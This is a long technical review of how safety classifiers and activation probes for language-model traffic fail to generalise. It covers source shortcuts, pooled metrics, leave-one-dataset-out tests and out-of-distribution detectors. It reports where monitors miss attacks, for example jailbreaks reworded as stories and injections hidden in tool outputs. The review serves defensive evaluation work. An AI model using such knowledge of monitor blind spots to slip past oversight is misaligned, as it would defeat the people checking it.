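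When a company adds a rule to its safety policy, it may have only a handful of violations to train on. In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2023), Balashankar, Ma and colleagues tested whether examples from existing rules can make up for the shortage. They trained PaLM, a language model with 62 billion parameters, on all the rules in a dataset except one. They then drew five random examples of the missing rule and added the 100 examples from the other rules that resembled them most. Finally, they used prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and learns only about 50,000 numbers that are fed into it along with the text.

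One of their datasets contains moral judgements on a five-point scale, grouped by the principle at stake. The table gives F1 scores in percent for the held-out principle. All columns except the first show results with prompt tuning, and the method in the last column picks examples by the words they share with the five.

| Principle left out | No new examples | Five examples | Five, plus 100 random | Five, plus 100 similar |
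|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 31.0 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 38.4 |
| Fairness | 24.5 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 37.3 |
| Betrayal | 23.2 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 36.8 |
| Degradation | 16.5 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 38.2 |
| Authority | 19.2 | 19.8 | 20.1 | 36.1 |

Adding a hundred random examples from the existing rules barely raised the scores, while adding a hundred similar ones raised every score by at least 6 points. Both sets were the same size, so the larger gain came from the relevance of the examples. The scores are still low, and a classifier with an F1 below 40% is far from usable.

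Results were better on the second dataset, toxic comments from Wikipedia. For threats, AUROC rose from 0.71 with no new examples to 0.76 with five, and to about 0.90 when the similar examples were added. Balashankar and colleagues write that no method improved on the original model with five examples alone, but prompt tuning with those five improved on it for all five toxicity rules.

This test is easier than detecting a new danger. The rules overlap, with a correlation of 0.68 between "toxic" and "obscene", so some of the borrowed comments may also have broken the new rule. The borrowed comments also come from the same website as the test comments. The method needs existing data that resemble the new violations, and a company's first examples of a new kind of weapons request might not resemble any data it already has.

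### More labels of the same kind

Collecting more labels from an existing source is often easier than finding a new one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of Washington, measured how much those extra labels help. Wu and Wei built six datasets of minimal pairs, with up to a million labels each, covering false statements, agreement with a user's false claims, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. They trained probes on 20 models with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured error as 1 − AUROC.

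With enough labels, the error levels off at a floor that depends on the model's size N, in billions of parameters:

E(N) = A·N<sup>−c</sup>

With D labels, the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

The error starts at 0.5, which is chance, and the last fraction is the part of the distance to the floor that remains. The constants A, B and *c* have to be fitted for each task and model family. For false statements and the Qwen2.5 models, with a probe that reads every layer, A is 0.147, *c* is 0.216 and B is 3,427. The formula then gives these errors:

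| Labels | 7-billion model | 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.319 | 0.279 |
| 10,000 | 0.140 | 0.116 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.095 | 0.083 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels reduces the smaller model's error by more than a quarter. The next 900,000 labels reduce it by only 0.005, because the error is almost at its floor. Past that point, a larger model or a better probe would help more than additional labels of the same kind.

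Wu and Wei also used the formula to make predictions. In one case they fitted it to models of up to 7 billion parameters, with at most 10,000 labels each, and set a target error of 0.13. The formula predicted that a 7-billion-parameter model would need 14,900 labels and a 14-billion-parameter model 7,230. Multiplying labels by parameters gives a rough measure of compute, which was slightly lower for the larger model. Later measurements confirmed the choice of the larger model, but the label estimate for the smaller one was too low, since it needed about 16,000 labels to reach even 0.15. In 45 such choices where one option clearly needed less compute, the formula picked the right one 33 times. Labels for a rare danger may cost far more than computing time, which would favour the larger model more often.

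With the largest number of labels, Wu and Wei predicted the error of the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Over whole curves, starting from 32 labels, they did so in 47% of cases. Developers usually have few labels for rare dangers, which puts them at the low end of those curves.

### Did the scaling tests leave the training distribution?

Only two of the six datasets, false statements and agreement with false claims, test a probe on types of fact that were kept out of training. A probe might train on birthplaces, for example, and be tested on marriages. For the other four, Wu and Wei put different pairs or pieces of content in the training and test sets but drew both sets from the same sources. The jailbreak test, for instance, uses the same collection of 261 disguises as the training data. The formula therefore describes how fast a probe learns a familiar distribution and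 doesn't predict how well it would detect a new kind of jailbreak.

The jailbreak results do show that changing the form of requests can greatly increase the number of labels a model needs, even when the training data has the same form. That dataset mostly reuses the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, placed inside role-play prompts or written in simple codes. To reach an error of 0.15, the 7-billion-parameter model needed about 330 labels for the plain requests and 61,000 for the disguised ones.

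Adding more training data from the same source can even make a probe perform worse on data from other sources. In one of Checkervarty's experiments, Llama-3.3-70B wrote training conversations about instruction following without any description of the test distributions. Raising the number of conversations from 80 to 590 lowered the probe's average AUROC from 0.778 to 0.712. In Wu and Wei's formula, extra labels always reduce the error, so it cannot produce this decline.

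The source of the training data can also put a floor on a probe's error. When Checkervarty trained instruction probes on generated conversations of the right kind, the fitted curves levelled off at a median AUROC of 0.84. With real conversations of the same kind, they reached 1.00. The probe and the monitored model were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the data. A modest number of real examples improved performance beyond the level that adding synthetic ones could reach. The gain McKenzie and colleagues got from 32 messages from the target setting fits this pattern.

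### How an added source creates a shortcut

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding data from a second hospital can make a medical image classifier worse, even when the added images make the training data more similar to the test data. Each hospital's images have their own artefacts, and a disease may be more common at one hospital than at the other. When it is, the artefacts predict the disease in the pooled data, so the classifier can learn to recognise the hospital.

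The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a developer pools two sources with these invented numbers:

| Source | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | 900 | 100 |
| Ordinary chats | 100 | 900 |

When a classifier is trained on either source alone, recognising the source doesn't help it, because every message comes from the same place. In the pooled data, a classifier that flags every message that reads like a red-team prompt is right for 1,800 of 2,000 messages. If all real traffic reads like ordinary chat, that classifier flags nothing. Adding the chats brought the training data closer to real traffic but also created this shortcut. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on one harmless dataset and one malicious one are an extreme case, because the source alone determines the label.

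The shortcut exists because the share of dangerous messages differs between sources, so the obvious remedy is to make the shares equal. Keeping 100 dangerous and 100 harmless messages from each source would do this but discard 1,600 of the 2,000 messages. Giving the 100 dangerous chats and the 100 harmless red-team prompts nine times their normal weight keeps all the data but makes training depend heavily on those 200 messages. Compton and colleagues found that balancing improved performance in only some cases. It can remove only the link between source and label, so any shortcut within a single source remains. Minimal pairs can remove some of those shortcuts too. Wu and Wei put both requests of a pair into the same jailbreak, so the jailbreak's wording carries no information about the label. Similarly, adding several writing styles to a deception probe's training data helps only if each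 style appears with both labels.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, by Markov, Zhang and colleagues, describes OpenAI's 2022 moderation system, an early safety classifier that combined public datasets, synthetic text and production traffic. The team used the current classifier's scores to choose informative traffic for people to label, because random samples contained so little harmful text. Public data differed from the traffic, so they also used domain-adversarial training. This method trains a second model to predict each text's source, and trains the classifier's internal representation to make those predictions fail.

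Hiding the source can backfire if dangerous messages are more common in one source than another. In the invented example, 90% of red-team prompts and 10% of chats are dangerous. A classifier that cannot tell the sources apart has to flag the same share of both. If it flags 50%, it will be wrong about at least 40% of the messages in each. No other share gives a lower average error, so a developer would have to balance the proportion of dangerous messages across sources before trying to hide the source.

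## When does mixing training sources hide failures?

Suppose a test set contains 9,950 messages of familiar kinds and 50 of a rare kind. A classifier gets 99% of the familiar messages right and 20% of the rare ones, so its overall accuracy is 98.6%. After the developer retrains it on a larger mixture, it gets 99.5% of the familiar messages right and none of the rare ones, yet its overall accuracy rises to 99.0%. The rare messages make up only 0.5% of the test set, so the drop from 20% to zero lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 points, while the gain on familiar messages raises it by almost 0.5.

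A pooled score can hide a failure in three ways. The groups may be unequal in size. The test messages may come from the same sources as the training messages, so nothing in the test is unfamiliar. Or each source may be wholly dangerous or wholly harmless, so a classifier can get the label right just by recognising the source.

### Averages over unequal groups

An average can hide failures on a small group of inputs. Google DeepMind's selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% but missed 42% of the attacks reworded as stories. An average can also hide a change in the type of error. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares a new jailbreak detector with another across 12 pairs of different training and test datasets. The new detector's mean accuracy was 1.59 points higher, but it missed 26.05% of attacks on average, compared with 16.74%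 for the other. Its false positive rate was lower, at 32.63% instead of 47.31%. The two had almost the same mean AUROC, so the new detector may just have a stricter threshold for flagging prompts. Even so, a service that switched to it for its higher accuracy would miss over 50% more attacks.

The choice of average also affects how much a weak group lowers the overall score. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) weights each benchmark's F1 score by its number of examples, so large benchmarks dominate. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) ranks guard models by the geometric mean of 19 group scores, which falls further than a plain mean when one score is low. Suppose 18 groups score 0.95 and one group, with 0.5% of the examples, scores 0.20. The size-weighted mean is then 0.946, the plain mean 0.911 and the geometric mean 0.875, but none of these shows which group is weak.

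### Hidden stratification

Breaking the score down by group helps only if someone has labelled the groups. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied the effects of what they called hidden stratification, where one label covers several kinds of case that nobody has told apart.

Their most worrying example is a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87, about the same as in earlier published work. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain. AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the cases had a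 drain, so they dominated the overall score. But those patients were already being treated, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

The same team found a milder version of this problem in a classifier for hip fractures. It detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups:

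- An expert can list the subgroups in advance and label the test set accordingly, but will miss any subgroup that isn't on the list.
- An expert can read the classifier's errors and look for a pattern, as the radiologist did. A very rare subgroup may produce too few errors for a pattern to stand out.
- An algorithm can cluster the test cases by the classifier's internal features. For pneumothorax, 17% of cases in the cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. On another X-ray dataset, the clusters did not separate the known subgroups well.

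*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore details that don't affect the label. The features may then no longer distinguish the subgroups, so clustering may fail. Unknown groups are also a problem for group robustness training, which, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), typically assumes that the developer can define the groups.

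Text classifiers can have equally uneven results. Neves and colleagues report that an early version of GuardNet had an F1 score of about 0.95 on most of its sources but about 0.65 on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful content. They could see this only because they scored each source separately.

### When the source gives away the label

When dangerous inputs are concentrated in the same sources in the test set as in training, a classifier can score higher by using the source as a shortcut, without getting better at recognizing danger.

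Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a classifier on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

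The combined figure can exceed both of the others because AUROC compares every positive case with every negative one. At these rates of pneumonia, about 73% of the pairs consist of a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai and a negative case from NIH, and a model can rank those correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Another network identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the images from these two systems, partly from a metal marker that technicians place in the corner.

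Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was split between the two hospital systems. Each set had 20,000 patients, 5% of them with pneumonia. The table gives AUROC on new images from the same two systems, with pneumonia split as in training, and on images from a third system in Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Same two systems | Indiana |
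|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The classifier scored better on familiar hospitals as the split became more uneven, but it did no better, and probably worse, in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases.

Pooling the data may well have improved the classifier while the combined test exaggerated how good it was. The classifier trained on all the data from both systems had an AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for classifiers trained on one system each, though these differences could be due to chance.

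Compton and colleagues checked whether a classifier uses this shortcut by dividing the test set into cases the shortcut would get right, such as sick patients from the hospital where the disease is more common, and cases it would get wrong, such as sick patients from the other hospital. Learning more about the disease should help with both. Adding a second hospital lowered accuracy on the worst group in 47 of 108 comparisons, and in 37 of those 47, accuracy rose on the cases the shortcut gets right and fell on the others. A developer could run the same check on a guard model by scoring harmless red-team prompts and dangerous ordinary chats separately.

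That check is impossible when every source has only one label. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 13,000 harmful prompts from an Anthropic red-team dataset and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval. The harmful prompts in its test set come from other collections, but the harmless ones again come from AlpacaEval. A classifier that flagged everything unlike AlpacaEval could get a perfect score on this test and then flag nearly every harmless message in real use.

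### Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation

Developers usually use cross-validation to test a classifier on data from several sources. They shuffle all the messages, divide them into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Every source then appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation divides the data by source instead. Developers train on all sources but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each source.

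Fomin compared the two methods in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 messages, 47% of them malicious. The messages include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless emails and instructions. After he merged two similar datasets, six were wholly malicious, five were wholly harmless and six were mixed. The classifiers were activation probes on four language models, and the table gives their AUROC.

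| Monitored model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, an AUROC of 0.996 means the probe ranks 4 in 1,000 pairs of messages wrongly. On unfamiliar datasets, it ranks 88 in 1,000 wrongly, 22 times as many.

The loss in accuracy varied greatly between datasets. Six had official test sets, so Fomin could compare the Llama probe's accuracy on each source when it was included in training and when it was left out.

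| Dataset | Contents | Source in training | Source left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | mixed | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small gaps mean little, especially for deepset, which has 116 official test messages.

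The sources in this collection are easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a message came from was right 89.1% of the time using the probe's activations, and 96.6% of the time using the more interpretable features that Fomin derived from activations. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

Given the published size and make-up of each dataset, a classifier that knew only a message's source and always gave that source's more common label would be right for about 90% of the messages. Ranking messages only by the share of malicious messages in their source would give an AUROC of about 0.97, higher than the probes achieved on datasets they had not seen. A cross-validation score of 0.996 is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned to recognise attacks. But datasets with only one label do not explain the whole gap between cross-validation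 and unseen datasets, because the gap averaged 12.5 points over five of the datasets that contain both labels.

Fomin works for the security company Zenity, and his paper compares the probes with other companies' detectors. He claims that at equal false positive rates the probes catch more indirect injections (those placed in outside data such as emails) than Meta's Prompt Guard 2, but in his results Prompt Guard 2 catches 37.3% and the probe 20.5%. The claim holds for two other detectors he tested. The main finding, by contrast, is unfavorable to his own probes.

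Medical evidence suggests that leaving out sources gives a less biased estimate of performance on a new source than cross-validation does. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. They set one source aside, used each method to estimate a classifier's AUROC from the other four, and then measured its actual AUROC on the fifth. On average, with each diagnosis weighted equally, cross-validation overestimated AUROC by 0.04 to 0.11 across four types of classifier, while estimates from leaving out sources ranged from 0.03 too low to 0.004 too high.

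Those are averages over five sources, and individual estimates could be far off. For one type of classifier, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.14. Leaving out each source in turn gives a developer a reasonable estimate of average performance on new sources, but little information about performance on any particular one.

### Seven remedies

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a probe rely less on the source. The table shows how each method changed performance on held-out datasets, apparently measured in accuracy. He tested the last method on Gemma 3 27B and the others on Llama 3.1 8B.

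| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Training the representation to conceal the source | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Weighting sources in inverse proportion to their size | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless messages | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Deleting 22 features identified as shortcuts | +0.7 |

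The 8.4-point gap is in AUROC, so these changes can't be subtracted from it, but none is large enough to suggest that the problem is solved. Training the representation to hide the source also gave unstable results across runs. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively and did not include group DRO.

Removing the directions that identify the source lowered average performance by 1.75 points. This average hid a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset of injected emails and a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the source directions also carried information about danger. This overlap is hard to avoid when most sources in the collection have only one label.

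### The missed HarmBench prompts

Even the more realistic AUROC of 0.912 hides the same probe's serious failure on HarmBench, where its recall is 42.8%. HarmBench's 400 prompts are 0.8% of the malicious messages, so they can change the pooled AUROC by at most 0.008.

The 42.8% is recall at a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would catch more, but the probe already flagged 6.8% of harmless messages at 0.5, so there is little room to lower it. Fomin reports recall at stricter thresholds only for HarmBench and AdvBench combined: 45.8% at a false positive rate of 0.4%, 63.9% at 3.0% and 67.0% at 4.4%. For HarmBench alone, David and Fomin measured an AUROC of 0.809 with a similar probe, which means that if a harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one at random, the probe scores the harmless one higher about one time in five. The threshold explains part of the low recall, but lowering it would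 mostly replace misses with false alarms.

The choice of which token's activations the probe uses matters more. Fomin's main probe used the last token of the user's message. When he switched to the last token before the model's reply, recall on HarmBench rose from 42.8% to 65.0%, and the false positive rate on the harmless datasets fell slightly, to about 6.2%. So at least 22 points of the shortfall came from the token position, not from the threshold or from information missing in the model.

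A developer without HarmBench would probably not have made that change, because it cut recall on the injected emails from 71.4% to 29.1% and lowered average accuracy from 81.8% to 78.9%. The pooled score was therefore higher at the position that missed more of HarmBench. A larger model did not help much either, as probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 caught 45.5% or 51.7% of HarmBench, depending on the layer.

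### What leaving out a dataset cannot show

Leaving out a dataset is a weak test if a similar one stays in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, so when Fomin left out one, the other remained. When he left out both, recall on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about a point. Developers can't tell from the category alone whether its datasets resemble each other.

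Datasets with different names may also share text. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) notes that the common benchmarks WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak draw on the same collection of user conversations. The overlap seems to have mattered little there, since F1 scores were only 2 to 3 points lower than on the full WildJailbreak benchmark when tested on 412 of its prompts chosen to share little wording with WildGuardMix and use attack strategies absent from it. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of messages were exact copies shared between datasets, all of them harmless. Leaving out one dataset does not remove copies of its messages from the others, so the false positive rates he reports may be slightly too low.

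An outside tester often can't hold out a training source, because developers rarely reveal what they trained on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined prompt injection detectors and found that only two had enough published information about their training data for an audit. The audit looked only for exact copies of test prompts, so it gives a lower bound on the overlap between training and test data.

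Even with unrelated datasets and complete records, each test uses a type of danger that somebody has already collected examples of. The results show how a classifier might do on another dataset of the kind that researchers publish, but not how it would do on a new type of weapons request or on messages from people in crisis who write unlike anyone in the existing data. No method of dividing the data can create such examples. Dividing by date, which *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists among the suggested safeguards, comes a little closer. A developer who trains on messages collected before a certain date and tests on later ones can at least see how the classifier would have handled dangers that were new at the time.

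### What to report in place of one figure

A useful report gives recall for each dangerous source and the false positive rate for each harmless one, at a single threshold that the developer chose without using the left-out data. It also gives the number of test messages used to calculate each figure. Such a report would reveal the failure of the classifier at the start of this section, which got 0 of 50 rare messages correct.

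A classifier's test results can depend as much on the harmless messages in the test as on the dangerous ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested Google's ShieldGemma on several harmful datasets, each paired with one of two harmless ones. At a 1% false positive rate, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless dataset was Alpaca, which contains ordinary instructions, but 15% to 31% when it was XSTest, which contains alarming but safe questions. WildGuard, another guard model, caught at least 97.5% with either. Averaging the results over both harmless datasets would blur this difference between the two models.

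If a developer still wants a pooled score, the developer's report should set it beside the score from ranking messages by source alone. An AUROC of 0.931 looks less impressive next to 0.861, and 0.996 next to 0.97. AUROC within each mixed source is also worth reporting, because recognising the source can't improve it. The report should include results from leaving out single datasets and whole categories, and identify the worst result. It should also list the dangers in the classifier's policy that had no test messages, because the results table won't show them.

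## Can a system recognise inputs unlike its training data?

Developers cannot collect test messages for a danger nobody has thought of. A system might still detect that a message is unlike anything in its training data and pass it to a person or a more expensive model. Out-of-distribution detection aims to identify such messages by scoring how much each input differs from the training data, regardless of its label. It scores individual messages, whereas drift tests measure changes across a whole stream of traffic.

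### Four scores for unfamiliarity

A neural classifier turns an input into a vector of activations *h*, and then into a raw score z<sub>c</sub> for each class *c*, here harmless and dangerous. The softmax function converts the raw scores into probabilities, p<sub>c</sub> = exp(z<sub>c</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(z<sub>k</sub>). Four measures of unfamiliarity are common:

- **Maximum softmax probability** is max<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub>. A low value counts as unfamiliar, on the theory that classifiers are less confident about new kinds of input.
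- **Energy** is −log Σ<sub>c</sub> exp(z<sub>c</sub>). A high value counts as unfamiliar, because it means that every raw score is low.
- **Mahalanobis distance**, squared, is min<sub>c</sub> (h − μ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (h − μ<sub>c</sub>). Here μ<sub>c</sub> is the average activation vector of class *c* in training, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the training activations vary in each direction. A deviation counts for more in a direction where they vary little.
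- **Nearest-neighbour distance** is the distance from *h* to its *k*-th nearest training example.

In an invented example, four training messages have the activations (−10, −1), (−10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 1). A message with activations (a, b) has a raw score of 5 + 0.1a − 0.8b for harmless and 2.5 − 0.15a − 0.8b for dangerous. In the table, the training messages form one group and *k* is 1.

| New message | Activations | Max. probability | Energy | Mahalanobis (squared) | Nearest neighbour |
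|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (10, 0) | 0.993 | −6.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | (−10, 0) | 0.50 | −4.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Off to one side | (10, 5) | 0.993 | −2.0 | 26 | 4 |
| In a gap | (0, 0) | 0.92 | −5.1 | 0 | 10 |

Maximum softmax probability flags the ambiguous message, which lies right next to two training messages. The message off to one side has two raw scores that are both lower by the same amount, so it gets the same 0.993 as the ordinary one. The energy score does reflect that drop. Only nearest-neighbour distance flags the message in the gap, which has no training message near it but sits exactly at the training average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero.

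Studies of image classifiers have found no score for detecting unfamiliar inputs that is best in every setting. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that the particular pairing of model and score explained over 20% of the variation in performance. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that when thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, every conventionally trained classifier tested also accepted most of the unfamiliar ones.

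### Training with outlier examples

Outlier exposure adds a second set of examples that belong to none of the classes, and trains the classifier to be unsure about them:

L = average loss on training data + α × average loss on outliers against equal probabilities

With two classes, the second term is lowest when the classifier gives every outlier a probability of 50%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that this improved the detection of most new classes of image but not of handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the photographs in the outlier set. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes whose form had changed. This loss of accuracy matters for safety classifiers, which should classify a misspelled request for a weapon correctly instead of returning a low-confidence result.

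Adding an explicit class for "anything else" has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but could not reliably put hamsters and mice there.

### Modelling safe use

Another approach is to model only harmless messages and flag whatever differs from them. This is useful because dangerous examples are scarce and the method needs none. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes T3, a detector built this way from about 40,000 harmless prompts in three public collections of instructions.

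T3 uses three general-purpose text encoders that each turn a prompt into a vector. It draws a ball around every safe prompt, reaching to that prompt's *k*-th nearest safe neighbour, and records whether a new message falls inside any ball and how many balls contain it. It also draws a ball around the new message, reaching to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other messages under test, and records whether any safe prompts fall inside and what share of them do. These four measurements from each of the three encoders give twelve numbers per message. A standard anomaly detector, fitted to the same twelve numbers for safe prompts, converts them into a score.

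The table compares one version of T3 with the guard model PolyGuard. It gives the false positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful messages in each dataset.

| Harmful messages from | T3, AUROC | T3, false positives | PolyGuard, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 2.0% | 53.2% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% | 72.0% |
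| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 87.1% |

Ganguly and colleagues describe the 2.0% as a 37-fold reduction from the best competitor, but they compare it with DuoGuard, which is not the best competitor in their own results. On the Davidson hate speech dataset, T3's figure is 3.5%, compared with 61.7% for DuoGuard and 10.7% for Perspective, a moderation service for online comments.

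A bigger problem is that, under the published protocol, the harmless test messages come from the same three collections as the training prompts, while OffensEval consists of social media posts. A detector that only distinguished posts from instructions could do very well on that test. T3's steady results in more than 14 languages are open to the same doubt. The training prompts were in English, so a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would catch all the harmful Japanese messages, and its false alarms would not show up in a test with no harmless Japanese messages.

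T3's scores may also depend on how common harmful messages are. Two of its four statistics use a ball around each message, which is larger when the other messages under test are farther away. In a benchmark, a harmful prompt has many similar prompts close by, so its ball is small and contains few safe prompts. A lone weapons request in live traffic would have mostly harmless neighbours, farther away, so its ball would be larger and contain more safe prompts. The request would probably look more typical than it would in a benchmark.

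Ganguly and colleagues also tested harmful requests rewritten as a student's questions, and T3 separated them from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. They conclude that T3 can detect attacks designed to resemble safe queries. But T3 may have been detecting the student's style, so genuine questions from chemistry students would be the natural control. When the safe and harmful examples both came from a dataset whose "safe" replies included profanity, neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance.

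### A detector that uses few features

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the activations of the monitored model. Distances become less informative when a vector has thousands of dimensions, so the method first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites each vector as a combination of features, of which typically only about 100 of 16,384 are active at a time.

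The simpler of their two detectors groups about 206,000 safe examples into clusters and keeps the set *M* of features that are active most often. A new example goes to the nearest cluster *c* and gets the score

s(x) = Σ<sub>j∈M</sub> |z<sub>j</sub>(x) − μ<sub>c,j</sub>|

where z<sub>j</sub> is the strength of feature *j* and μ<sub>c,j</sub> is its average in the cluster. The other detector learns which features to keep in each cluster. The table gives recall at a 5% false positive rate, averaged over requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks.

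| Monitored model | Frequent features | Learned features | Gaussian mixture | Probe trained on unsafe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 67.5% | 68.5% | 66.4% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 45.0% | 38.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.9% | 58.1% | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 53.5% | 71.9% | 72.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26.4% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 28.7% | 35.9% | 34.3% | 87.6% |

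Chen and colleagues report that, on the five larger models, the detector built without unsafe examples scores 0.04 to 0.08 lower in AUROC than the probe. Its recall is more than 20 points lower on every model. But the probe had labelled examples of unsafe data, so the comparison does not show which detector would do better on a new kind of danger.

The sparse features themselves add little. The Gaussian mixture, an old method that models the safe activations as a blend of bell-shaped clusters, did about as well as the learned version. A third variant, which picked the most frequent features separately for each cluster, had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.904 when all clusters shared one set. This is some evidence against the theory that the useful features differ from one neighbourhood to the next.

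False alarms were a serious problem on new kinds of harmless text. The detectors flagged between 12% and 92% of everyday sentence-completion exercises and ordinary requests for help, depending on the model. When the test included this text, the simpler detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the six models, it usually scored the new harmless text as stranger than the unsafe text.

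Unsafe and new harmless examples tended to fall into different clusters, so Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. AUROC rose to at least 0.962, and the false positive rate on the new harmless text fell to 4.1% or less. However, this step used labelled examples of both unsafe text and the new domain, so the results provide little evidence of how the method would perform on the next new domain.

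### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different properties

These false alarms follow from what the detectors measure. A message can be familiar or unfamiliar, and harmless or dangerous, in any combination.

| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "How do I bake bread?" | The same question in Swahili, for a classifier trained on English |
| Dangerous | A polite question about medicine doses from someone planning an overdose | A request for a weapon in an invented code |

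An unfamiliarity score gives the right answer for the bread question in English and the coded weapons request. It raises a false alarm over the Swahili question and misses the question about doses. A nurse could send that question word for word, so no score can separate the two senders without context, such as what the user wrote earlier. The purpose of many other dangerous requests is clear from their text, but they are written in fluent, ordinary language, like the cyberattacks that Google DeepMind's team had rewritten as stories.

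Because dangerous messages are so rare, unfamiliar harmless messages probably far outnumber unfamiliar dangerous ones, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar messages would mostly flag harmless ones. Unfamiliarity is a poor reason to block a message, though it could be a reason to send one for a second check.

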